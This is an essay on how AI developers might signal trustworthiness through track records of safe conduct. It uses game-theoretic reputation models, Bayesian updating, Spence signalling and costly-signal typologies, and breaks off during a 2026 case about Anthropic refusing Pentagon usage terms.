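# Signalling trustworthiness of AI developers through track records of safe conduct

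## What a developer's past conduct is supposed to show

An artificial intelligence (AI) developer's track record of safe conduct is what outsiders know about how it has handled the risks of its systems: the tests it ran before a release, the products it held back, the accidents it disclosed and the promises it kept. Regulators, customers and competitors can treat a good record as evidence that the developer will handle its next system safely. Lenders reason the same way about borrowers, and shoppers about sellers. Economists have studied this reasoning with formal models of reputation since about 1980.

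Suppose a regulator must decide whether a developer may release a new system based on the developer's own tests, or must first open the system to a long outside inspection. The new system may be more dangerous than anything the developer has released before. The regulator cannot see the developer's motives and knows less about the technology than the developer does. In OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark gave this gap in information as one reason why conventional regulation may work less well for AI. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a regulator who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient. The regulator also cannot safely wait for failures to show which developers are careless, because some failures of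 advanced systems could be irreversible.

Developers' own statements are a poor substitute for a record of safe conduct. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) cited a count of more than 80 organisations that had adopted AI ethics principles by 2019, but objected that the principles often didn't specify how to carry them out. They wanted developers to show that they are trustworthy through behaviour that others can verify.

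### Type and reputation

In game theory, a player's "type" is the set of motives that determines how it will act and that others can only infer. The two types that matter here are the trustworthy developer, which acts safely even when unsafe conduct would benefit it and go unpunished, and the opportunist, which acts safely only while doing so serves its interests. A company's "motives" are shorthand for what its leaders, owners and internal rules lead it to do.

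Dividing agents into two types is a simplification, since people and firms differ by degree. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, gives each agent a number, H, for how much it dislikes falling short of a promise by one unit of effort. The agent keeps its promise if H is at least as large as what it would save per unit by shirking. On this account, whether an agent is trustworthy depends on the size of the temptation as well as on H.

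A developer's reputation, in the game-theoretic sense, is the probability an observer assigns, on the record so far, to the developer being the trustworthy type. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a monopolist who faces a series of possible competitors. A "weak" monopolist loses money by fighting a newcomer, while a "strong" one gains from the fight. The newcomers cannot tell which they face, so they start with some probability that the monopolist is strong and revise it after each move they observe. In a companion paper, *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) call this kind of probability the player's "reputation". Because it depends on what the observer knows, two observers with different information can disagree about the same developer while both reasoning correctly.

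Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, distinguishes trust, the expectation that an agent will do something, from reputation, a belief about what type of agent it is. In his simplest model of trust, the seller has no hidden motives. It can spend an amount e on making a product that works, for which buyers pay 1, or spend nothing and sell a dud at the same price. Buyers who get a dud never buy again. If the seller values a payment in the next period at δ times a payment now, honest selling is more profitable whenever δ is greater than e. Buyers can then rely on the seller without thinking well of its character, but only while that condition holds. A regulator who wants to know how a developer will behave after its incentives change needs to know the developer's type.

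### How conduct changes a reputation

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The odds form is the simplest, where the odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability an observer assigns to a developer being a given type before seeing a piece of conduct, and the posterior is the probability assigned afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the conduct is from the trustworthy type as from the opportunist.

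Suppose a regulator thinks a new developer has a 25 percent probability of being trustworthy, or odds of 1 to 3. The developer then finds a fault shortly before a launch and postpones it. Assume a trustworthy developer would always do this and an opportunist would do it half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 1/2, which is 2, so the odds rise to 2 to 3 and the probability to 40 percent. A second postponement raises it to 57 percent and a third to 73 percent, provided each is a fresh choice with the same probabilities. If the developer had launched with the fault and the regulator had found out, the likelihood ratio would have been zero, and so would the probability that the developer is trustworthy. Kreps and Wilson's monopolist loses its reputation in the same way the first time it fails to fight an entrant. If an opportunist would also have postponed every time, the likelihood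 ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 25 percent however many times the developer postpones.

The reputation a developer needs depends on the stakes. James recounts the sociologist James Coleman's rule that you should trust someone when the odds that they are trustworthy exceed the ratio of the loss from misplaced trust to the gain from justified trust. If a mistaken approval would do 20 times as much harm as a sound approval would do good, the regulator in the example needs odds above 20 to 1, a reputation of more than 95 percent. Starting from odds of 1 to 3, the developer needs six postponements to reach that level. If the next system could do ten times as much harm, the developer needs ten postponements in total. A record that justified trust in one system may therefore be insufficient for a more dangerous one, even though the regulator thinks no worse of the developer.

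### Motives, competence and luck

If a developer has released ten systems without serious harm, its people may have good motives. They may instead just be skilled at finding faults, as an opportunist can be, or they may have been careless and lucky.

A developer can easily have good motives without competence, or the reverse. Avin and colleagues write that trust in a technical artefact rests mainly on competence and reliability, whereas trust in people and institutions also rests on motives and integrity. Their proposals, such as outside audits and shared incident reports, mostly don't address motives. Askell and colleagues describe a failure of competence, in which a company that is overconfident about its system may spend too little on safety and unintentionally let down its rivals and the public. A regulator has to worry about both bad motives and incompetence, but they call for different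 remedies. Training and better tests can help a well-meaning developer that misses risks, but they do little about one that sees the risks and goes ahead.

Whether a developer causes harm depends partly on luck. Its conduct is safe if it ran the tests and acted on the results, judged by what it could have known, but harm also depends on users, attackers and chance. In one of Cabral's models, a badly made product always breaks, so a product that works proves that the seller took care. This doesn't hold for AI, because a developer can skip its tests and still release a system that happens to hurt nobody. A regulator who counts only accidents will misjudge that developer, as well as a careful one that has an accident.

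### Signals and commitments

A signal changes what an observer believes about the developer, while a commitment changes the developer's incentives by making later unsafe conduct less attractive or impossible. A regulator can rely on a strong enough commitment even from an opportunistic developer, but a signal is useful only if such a developer would have been less likely than a trustworthy one to send it.

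International relations scholars have worked out the distinction in most detail. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe "sunk costs", which a state incurs immediately, whatever it does later. These costs don't change the state's later incentives, so they can reassure others only by revealing something about the state. "Tying hands" means making a promise more damaging to break, for instance by making it in public. The most drastic option, which they call a foreclosure guarantee, removes the state's ability to break the promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same terms to AI policy, giving public commitments to test models as an example of tying hands and licensing requirements as an example of sunk costs.

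A signal's cost matters because it can deter imitators. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* gives the standard case, in which a resolved person sends a signal so costly that an unresolved person is unlikely to copy it. A bare statement of good intentions lacks this deterrent, and Rosenstock (2023) argues in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that such a statement cannot by itself signal ethical intent. Rosenstock also argues that observers may read any visible act or omission of a developer as a signal, whether or not the developer meant it as one.

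A track record is primarily a signal, but it can also become something of a commitment once the developer has a good reputation to lose. Patell and Guest make the same observation about states, whose signals often put their reputations at risk and so alter their later choices.

### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model of why companies might cut corners on safety even though they would all prefer a safer industry. Two rival developers, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, whether to build safely or cut corners. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

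| | B builds safely | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A builds safely | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| A cuts corners | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B builds safely, A gets 1.5 by cutting corners and 1 by building safely. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by doing the same and −1 by building safely. Cutting corners is better for A either way. The same holds for B, so both get 0 when they could have had 1 each by building safely. If A thinks B will build safely with probability p, A expects to get 1 − p/2 more by cutting corners than by building safely, and this is at least one half however much A trusts B. Kreps and colleagues state the game more generally, with any number above 1 in place of 1.5 and any number below 0 in place of −1, as long as the two add up to less than 2, so that the players cannot do as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by both building safely.

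Askell and colleagues use a more general version of this table for AI companies, in which "cooperate" means developing AI responsibly. They warn that real safety efforts come in degrees, and that a company may not be able to tell whether its rival is keeping an agreement.

A regulator and a developer are in unequal positions, and their situation resembles the trust game, a one-sided variant of the prisoner's dilemma that the economist David Kreps introduced in 1990. The regulator moves first and decides whether to trust the developer. If it withholds trust, the game ends. Otherwise, the developer either honours the trust by acting safely or exploits it. The regulator likes honoured trust best and exploited trust least. An opportunistic developer would rather exploit trust than honour it, but would rather honour it than receive none. In a single round it will exploit trust, so a regulator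 who knows this will withhold it, although both would be better off if the regulator gave trust and the developer honoured it. If the regulator thinks the developer may be trustworthy, its decision depends on the developer's reputation and the ratio of potential losses to gains.

A user can adopt a product without trusting its developer. James lets a distrustful party pay for monitoring, which catches a shirker with some probability. In his model, a monitored agent is more likely to work honestly than a trusted one, so good behaviour under inspection is an imperfect guide to behaviour without it. *Trust or Check?* (2026) takes a related approach to AI users and developers who interact repeatedly. The users' strategies differ in when they adopt a system and how often they check its outputs.

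### The inference and its premises

The argument is that a developer that has behaved safely so far is probably trustworthy, so the regulator can trust it with a more dangerous system. The following sections test the argument's four premises.

1. The record is accurate. What the regulator knows of the developer's actions must match what the developer did, including incidents that the developer would have preferred to keep to itself.

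2. An opportunist would have acted differently. Otherwise the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record is no evidence of type. In a separating equilibrium, a stable pattern of play in which different types act differently, conduct reveals type; in a pooling equilibrium all types act alike and it reveals nothing. Dasgupta, in *Trust as a Commodity*, describes how honest and dishonest people may both behave honestly, for different reasons, because both are investing in their reputations.

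3. The type does not change. The regulator observes the developer of the past and has to trust the developer of the future, which may have other leaders or other aims. Patell and Guest call the corresponding difficulty between states the "type shift problem".

4. Future temptations resemble past ones. Patell and Guest's "power shift problem" is that a state's behaviour under today's constraints may be a poor guide to what it would do with far more power. For a developer the prize for unsafe conduct may grow with the capability of its systems, and in James's terms an agent whose H clears the threshold for a small temptation can fall below it for a large one.

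## Why players cooperate in a repeated game with a known end

A clean record is evidence of good motives only if an opportunist would have acted differently. When both sides know when their relationship will end, classical game theory implies that an opportunist misbehaves from the first round, so a single safe choice would identify a trustworthy player. For an AI developer, the end might be the release of a system so powerful that regulators could no longer punish the developer. But in 1982 four economists showed that a small doubt about one player's motives can lead an opportunist to behave well until shortly before the end.

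### Backward induction

Suppose developers A and B play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with the same payoffs each round. Cooperating means building safely, and defecting means cutting corners. Each developer sees what the other did in earlier rounds and wants the highest total payoff for itself.

No rounds follow round 100, and defecting gives each player more whatever the other does, so both defect. In round 99, each knows that both will defect in round 100 regardless, so cooperating would gain nothing later and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. Both end with 0 when they could have had 100 each. Solving the game from the last round to the first is called backward induction.

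The argument depends on both players knowing in advance which round is the last. Without a known last round, cooperation can continue because a player who defects loses the other's cooperation in all later rounds. The general version of this result is the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended to players who discount the future. Under the theorem, patient enough players in a game without end can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the worst payoff the others can force on it.

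Backward induction also requires the players' rationality to be "common knowledge", meaning that each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on without limit. A player with doubts may do better by cooperating. For example, against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, defecting in all 100 rounds earns 1.5, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 100.5.

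### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten found that the same reasoning rules out deterrence. *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells his story of a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 elsewhere and the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

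It seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few entrants to deter the rest. If it fought seven entrants and the next nine stayed out, it would have earned 45 with four towns left, compared with 40 from sharing the market in all 20 towns. But in the twentieth town there is nobody left to deter, so the chain will share and the last competitor will enter. The chain therefore gains nothing by fighting in the nineteenth town. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every competitor enters and the chain never fights. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, called this a "disturbing disagreement between plausible game behavior and game theoretical reasoning".

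In this argument, the chain's record has no effect, however long. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that a competitor who has watched the chain fight every previous entrant should still expect it to share the market next time. The competitor is certain of the chain's motives, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a prior probability of zero, so a record can matter only to an observer who starts with some doubt.

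### The 1982 theorem

Kreps and colleagues added such a doubt to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their notation, a is the payoff from defecting on a cooperator (1.5 in the example) and b is the payoff from cooperating with a defector (−1). B is rational, but it thinks there is a small probability, δ, that A can play only "tit-for-tat", which means cooperating in the first round and then copying B's previous move. Otherwise A is rational and cares only about its total payoff. A knows which is true, and both players know the number of rounds, N. (This δ is not the one that measured patience in the earlier model of the honest seller.)

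The rational A is an opportunist. The tit-for-tat A resembles a trustworthy player in one important respect. If B has just cooperated, it cooperates even in the last round, when it would gain more by defecting and B could no longer punish it.

The theorem concerns sequential equilibria, in which each player does the best it can from every point of the game onwards, given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The economists proved limits on how much defection any such equilibrium can contain, rather than solving for play near the end, which is complicated. In the steps below, q is B's current probability that A is the tit-for-tat player, and n is the number of rounds left, including the present one.

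1. Once it is common knowledge that A is rational, backward induction takes over. Both defect in every remaining round and earn 0.

2. If B defected in the last round, a rational A defects now. Tit-for-tat would defect too, so cooperating would expose A as rational and earn it nothing afterwards.

3. If B cooperated in the last round, B can expect at least qn + b from the rest of the game. It can cooperate until A defects and then defect for good. This earns n against tit-for-tat, and against a rational A it costs B at most one round of being exploited.

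4. If B defected in the last round, it can still expect at least q(n − 1) + 2b. B cooperates once while A punishes it, which costs b, and is then in the position of step 3 with one round fewer.

5. A rational A can expect at least q(n − 1) + 3b − a. If A plays tit-for-tat, any exploitation goes back and forth between the players, so A's total ends up within a − b of B's. Subtracting a − b from B's minimum in step 4 gives A's minimum.

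6. Suppose B has just cooperated. If a rational A defects, it exposes itself and gets at most a now and 0 afterwards. If it cooperates, it gets at least b now and, by step 5, at least q(n − 2) + 3b − a later. Cooperating is better whenever n is greater than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q.

While A behaves as tit-for-tat would, q stays at its starting value, δ. A rational A therefore imitates tit-for-tat exactly as long as the number of rounds left is more than

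(2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ.

The last two steps deal with B. By cooperating, B can earn 1 in every round until A's imitation may stop, and each early defection lowers B's total. With a = 1.5 and b = −1, B gets 1.5 for defecting and −1 in the round in which it wins A back, a total of 0.5 instead of 2. An equilibrium can include only a limited number of such losses, so the number of rounds in which anyone defects stays below a limit that depends on a, b and δ but not on N. In a very long game, the players therefore cooperate nearly all the time. If an equilibrium has defection earlier than one round before A's threshold, there is another in which the players skip it and both do at least as well. So in equilibria that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other, cooperation continues unbroken until about that point.

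With a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is (3 + 4 + 0.2)/0.1, or 72 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a rational A therefore imitates tit-for-tat for at least the first 928. If δ is only 0.01, the threshold rises to 702 rounds, and the proof does not guarantee any cooperation in a game of 500. The economists call their bounds loose. When δ = 1, B is sure that A plays tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but the formula allows defection in the last ten. Actual cooperation may therefore last longer than the proof guarantees.

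Step 6 also determines what B can learn. Until the threshold, the rational A and the tit-for-tat A respond identically to everything B does (this is called pooling), so the likelihood ratio of each cooperative move is 1. B starts with a 10 percent probability that A is the tit-for-tat player, and after 928 rounds of cooperation the probability is still 10 percent. B is right to expect cooperation in the next round, but it has learned nothing from A's good behaviour about what A will do in the last round.

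B can cooperate without being fooled. The economists describe a case in which A is rational and B knows it, but A isn't sure that B knows. A imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because B also benefits from cooperating. They extend this to a case in which A knows that B knows, but B is unsure whether A knows this, and so on indefinitely. As long as A's rationality is not common knowledge, the players can keep cooperating until near the end. An outsider who sees B willingly dealing with A therefore cannot conclude that B thinks well of A's motives.

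### Doubt about payoffs

No fixed set of payoffs for a single round, added up over the game, would make a rational player follow tit-for-tat, because its moves depend on earlier rounds. Kreps and colleagues therefore built a second model in which the only uncertainty is about the payoffs in each round. A player may "enjoy" cooperation, meaning that its a is below 1, so it prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator.

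Doubt about only one player's motives does not change the outcome. Suppose A may enjoy cooperation, but everyone knows that B has ordinary payoffs. B will defect in the last round. Even if A enjoys mutual cooperation, it will defect too, because it prefers the payoff of 0 from mutual defection to being exploited. Since both players defect in the last round whatever A's motives are, backward induction leads to defection in every earlier round, as before.

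If each player thinks the other may enjoy cooperation, there is an equilibrium in which both cooperate until the last few rounds. A single defection would convince the other player that the defector has ordinary payoffs, and both would then defect for the rest of the game. But other equilibria have no lasting cooperation. Even two players who are certain that both enjoy cooperation will defect if each expects the other to, because cooperating alone is the worst result for each.

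Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, add two qualifications. A small probability that a player always cooperates has no effect on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because an unconditional cooperator never punishes and so gives its opponent no reason not to defect. A small probability that a player follows tit-for-tat does have an effect. They also prove, for a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, that if all the possible payoffs are close enough to the ordinary ones, both players defect throughout, however long the game is. The second model of 1982 therefore depends on there being a chance, even a small one, that a player's payoffs differ substantially from the ordinary ones.

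For two rival AI developers, this means that A's belief that B might be safe under all circumstances gives A no reason to be safe. The chain store gains from a reputation for fighting because competitors who expect a fight stay out of the market. By contrast, a player in the prisoner's dilemma who expects cooperation still gains by defecting. A regulator who can withhold approval is more like the chain store's competitor than like a rival developer.

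This is why doubt about one side's payoffs was enough in the chain-store model of Kreps and Wilson. In one of their examples, the entrants think there is a 10 percent chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting. An entrant gains half a unit if the monopolist lets it in and loses half a unit if the monopolist fights. However many entrants there are, all but the last three stay out. Nobody learns anything about the monopolist while they stay out, because nobody challenges it. A good reputation can thus prevent the tests that would show whether it is deserved.

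### Predation and tiny doubts

Milgrom and Roberts applied the idea to predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts prices at a loss to drive out a rival. Many economists had dismissed the practice as irrational, since the firm loses money and new rivals can appear as soon as it raises prices again. In the model, a firm that chooses freely always loses by fighting a single entrant. But entrants see a small chance that the firm instead follows a simple rule, either to fight every time or to share the market every time.

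Even a very small probability that the firm always fights is enough to deter entry. Suppose every potential entrant could earn elsewhere at least three quarters of what it would earn from unopposed entry. It will then enter only if it puts the chance of a fight at 25 percent or less. Each fight therefore at least quadruples the probability entrants assign to the firm always fighting. If that probability starts near one in a thousand, a firm that fights every time will face at most four entrants, no matter how many markets it has. The limit is nine if it starts near one in a million, and 14 if it starts near one in a billion.

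Unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, these fights raise the firm's reputation, because the entrants thought the firm might well give way. Once they are sure that it will fight, they learn nothing from another fight. How much the same act reveals can therefore change from round to round, depending on what observers expected.

The model also predicts that a firm will accept a larger loss in a fight to build its reputation when it has more markets left to protect and when it values future profits more. An opportunist with a long future ahead may therefore accept a large loss to look like another type, so the size of the loss doesn't by itself show that the actor's motives are unusual.

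Milgrom and Roberts give several reasons why outsiders might have such doubts about a firm. The firm may be playing a larger game that outsiders cannot see, or it may have committed itself to a course of action. Firms also consist of many people with their own preferences and information, so their joint decisions need not maximise any single goal. These reasons also apply to AI developers, and outsiders cannot easily rule them out.

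### Choosing the doubt

Fudenberg and Maskin showed that these results depend heavily on which doubt the theorist assumes. They proved that a long enough two-player game can have an equilibrium that comes close to almost any outcome giving each player more than the other can hold it to. This requires only the possible presence of a suitable "crazy" type of player, however improbable. The type can be very simple when both players prefer the outcome to an equilibrium of the single round. It follows a chosen schedule of actions as long as everyone else has followed it, and otherwise plays the single-round equilibrium from then on.

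In the prisoner's dilemma above, the schedule might have both players cooperate in two rounds out of three and A exploit B in the third. A then averages about 1.17 a round and B about 0.33, which is still better for B than the 0 from permanent defection. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other is bound to this schedule, rational players who aren't bound to it can also follow it until near the end. In a long enough game, a small chance of many more profitable rounds is worth more than the single gain from breaking the schedule.

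A theorist can derive cooperation, exploitation or a mixture of the two by choosing which doubts the players have about each other. The 1982 theorem shows that cooperation follows from doubt about whether a player is committed to tit-for-tat, but it doesn't show that doubt in general favours cooperation. The objection implies that an opportunistic developer building a record will imitate whatever conduct observers associate with trustworthy developers. If regulators expect a trustworthy developer to publish many safety reports, an opportunist has a reason to publish them, whether or not they make its systems safer.

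One reply is that some doubts are more reasonable than others. Fudenberg and Maskin accept this themselves, and suggest judging an equilibrium by how plausible the irrationality behind it is. Tit-for-tat is a good candidate because it is simple and won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Milgrom and Roberts had already conceded that the choice of doubt "may appear arbitrary" and proposed a test: a hypothesis about a player should not lead to behaviour that refutes it. Guttman, in *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, derives the uncertainty about tit-for-tat players from an evolutionary model instead of assuming it. His model predicts more voluntary cooperation in societies where people move around less.

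Weinstein and Yildiz answer the objection that the unusual types are irrational. They prove that for any plan, including tit-for-tat, a rational player can have beliefs about the payoffs in each round that make that plan the only rational one. But their construction uses players who don't know their own payoffs, and because it works for every plan, it doesn't help us choose among them.

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, give a different reply that avoids the choice. They consider a patient player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once. They identify the single action the patient player would most like to commit to, and assume only that opponents see some chance of a type that always takes it. In every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient player then earns nearly as much as it would from the commitment,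 or more. The result holds whatever other types the opponents consider possible, although Levine and Fudenberg have to modify it for games in which the players do not move at the same time.

Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, illustrate the result with a firm that can make high or low effort and customers who can buy a customised product or a standard one. Customers prefer the customised product only if they think high effort is at least 50 percent likely. Suppose they initially think there is a 1 percent chance that the firm is committed to always making high effort, and an opportunistic firm decides to make high effort every time. A customer who buys the standard product thinks high effort is at most 50 percent likely, so seeing high effort at least doubles the probability that the firm is committed. After six such purchases, that probability is at least 64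 percent, and every later customer buys the customised product. This holds whatever other types of firm customers consider possible.

The result sets a minimum for a patient firm's payoff, but it doesn't ensure that customers learn what kind of firm they face. Mailath and Samuelson note that in some equilibria the committed firm and the opportunist both put in high effort in every period, so customers can never tell them apart. The reply to Fudenberg and Maskin therefore gives a reason to expect good conduct, but not to treat it as evidence of good motives.

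The reputation effect is also weaker when both players stay in the game for many rounds. Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which one player could earn 10 in every round, but adding a 10 percent chance that it is an "enforcement" type allows an equilibrium in which it earns much less. The second player is convinced that the first will keep acting well, but is afraid to respond in the way that would be best for both, because the enforcement type would punish that response. *Reputation in perturbed repeated games* establishes a minimum payoff that holds whichever other types are possible, but this minimum is generally lower than the one for a player who faces a series of one-time opponents. Levine and Fudenberg's model is a good fit for customers who buy once, but not for a regulator who deals with the same few developers for years, so the objection still partly applies to regulators.

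### Other explanations

Some economists explain cooperation and deterrence in finite games without assuming that some players are unusual types. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* keeps the usual payoffs but removes common knowledge of the number of rounds. The players always know the number to within one, and nearly always know it exactly, but this slight uncertainty is enough to make cooperation possible. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, has players assign their own probabilities to each later move instead of assuming that everyone plays an equilibrium. A chain store that expects competitors to extrapolate from its past behaviour has good reason to fight.

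Trockel was dissatisfied with solving the chain-store paradox by adding doubts about the chain's motives, which Selten's story doesn't contain. In Trockel's version, the chain secretly decides how to respond before the competitor decides whether to enter, so the competitor can expect a fight without thinking the chain irrational. Selten concluded that people reason in more limited ways than the theory assumes. *Finite rationalizability and cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma (1987)* cites work that derives cooperation from limits on the complexity of players' strategies.

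These explanations have different implications for interpreting a track record. In the 1982 theorem, cooperation depends on a real or imagined chance that A is not an opportunist. When the players are merely unsure about the number of rounds, they can cooperate for most of the game even if all of them are opportunists and know this about each other.

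## When restraint reveals a trustworthy developer

An opportunist cooperates for most of a long game, so good conduct in those rounds is weak evidence of a player's motives. Observers learn more from a round in which an opportunist would rather defect. For an AI developer, this is a decision in which restraint means giving up more than a good reputation is worth.

### Spence's model

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used the job market to explain how a costly choice can reveal a hidden quality. In his model, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 but a more productive worker only 1/2. Spence assumed that education doesn't raise productivity. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else.

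Every worker would gain 1 from the higher wage. A less productive worker would have to spend y on education to get it, which isn't worthwhile if y is above 1. A more productive worker would have to spend only y/2, which is worthwhile if y is below 2. With a requirement between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and employers are right to pay them more. This is a separating equilibrium. If education cost every worker the same, they would all make the same choice, so no requirement could separate them, however expensive it was.

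### The condition for developers

Suppose a developer can earn an extra G by releasing a system before finishing its tests. If it does, outsiders find out and stop trusting it. Let R be how much an opportunist's expected future earnings would then fall. An opportunist releases early if G is greater than R.

A trustworthy developer would also lose R, but its leaders and internal rules weigh against unsafe conduct for its own sake. If M is the weight they give to this, the developer holds back as long as G is less than R + M. The two types therefore act differently when

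R < G < R + M.

If G is below R, both types hold back and observers learn nothing. If G is above R + M, both release. The trustworthy type defined earlier acts safely even when it has no reputation to lose, so its M must be larger than G.

R depends on what observers conclude from restraint. In a separating equilibrium, they are certain that a developer that holds back is trustworthy, so an opportunist that held back would convince them too. Full separation therefore requires G to exceed even the reward for being fully trusted.

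Restraint can still partly separate trustworthy developers from opportunists when a perfect reputation is worth more than an early release. Suppose an early release is worth $100 million, and a developer that observers think is trustworthy with probability p gains $300 million times p in later business. The prior probability is 0.12, and trustworthy developers always hold back. Opportunists would not all release early, because holding back would then earn one of them a reputation worth $300 million. Nor would they all hold back, because the probability would stay at 0.12 and the reputation would be worth only $36 million. In equilibrium, each opportunist holds back with probability 3/11. Observers then think a developer that holds back has a one in three chance of being trustworthy, which makes its reputation worth exactly $100 million. If a perfect reputation were worth $900 million instead,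 every opportunist would hold back, and observers would learn nothing. A given sacrifice therefore reveals less when customers and regulators reward a reputation for safety more.

The power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe makes it even harder to separate trustworthy developers from opportunists, because R includes whatever an opportunist hopes to gain later from more powerful systems.

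The other half of the condition, that the trustworthy type abstains, can also fail. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a credible signal must hurt a dishonest sender but need not hurt an honest one. States that want to reassure each other often have only signals that hurt both types of sender, because restraint leaves even a well-meaning state more vulnerable. A careful developer may likewise fear that delay will let a careless rival take the lead. If some trustworthy developers would release early for this reason, restraint is weaker evidence of good motives, and an early release no longer proves bad ones.

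### One hard test against ten easy ones

Suppose a regulator assigns a 0.12 probability to a developer being trustworthy, or odds of about 0.136. The developer then completes ten routine releases without misconduct. A trustworthy developer would always do this, while an opportunist would pass each round with probability 0.99, and all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.904, or about 1.11, which raises the probability that the developer is trustworthy only to about 0.13.

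If the developer instead faces a single test that an opportunist would pass with probability 0.2, the likelihood ratio is 5. The odds rise to 0.68 and the probability to 0.41. About 160 routine rounds would have the same effect.

Even so, a regulator who needs odds of 20 to 1, as in the earlier example of a dangerous release, would need to see the developer pass four such tests. The result is also sensitive to how often the regulator thinks an opportunist would pass. If an opportunist would pass the hard test half the time, the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability rises only to 0.21. If a trustworthy developer would pass with probability 0.6 and an opportunist with probability 0.2, the ratio is 3.

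### Four kinds of costly signal

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, the political scientist Kai Quek classifies signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. The classification adds instalment costs and reducible costs to the tied hands and sunk costs described earlier. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) applies all four to AI and includes a case study of how companies signal by the way they develop and release language models. The examples in the table come from that work.

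| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender avoids the cost | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Investment in large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later, often repeatedly | None | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost | Investment in models that are easier to interpret |

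Tying hands comes closest to Spence's logic, since a promise burdens a developer that means to keep it much less than one that means to break it. But this works only if the penalty for breaking the promise exceeds the gain, and if the public notices the breach and cares about it.

A testing facility costs an opportunist as much to build as a trustworthy developer. Building one therefore distinguishes the two only if the trustworthy developer benefits more from it, for instance because it wants to know the results even when they are inconvenient.

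Observers can check over time whether instalment costs are being paid. Quek's example is a nuclear base abroad, which a state must keep paying to guard and maintain after building it. But the state may stop paying, so a promise of future instalments may need to be backed by a penalty. A developer that promises to monitor its models can likewise cut the monitoring budget when money or computing power runs short.

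Reducible costs work like a refundable deposit. A developer that spends heavily on interpretable models can recover some of the money by using them to find faults, but loses this benefit if it ignores the faults. In Quek's experiments, tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs made a signal more credible only when the costs were high, whereas reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments measured what people believed, so they don't show that people are right to trust a low-cost signal of this kind.

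Real acts usually combine several kinds of cost. Three decisions by AI developers in 2026 show how hard it is to estimate what an opportunist would have done.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In July 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. That autumn the department told the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's demand. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or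 might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

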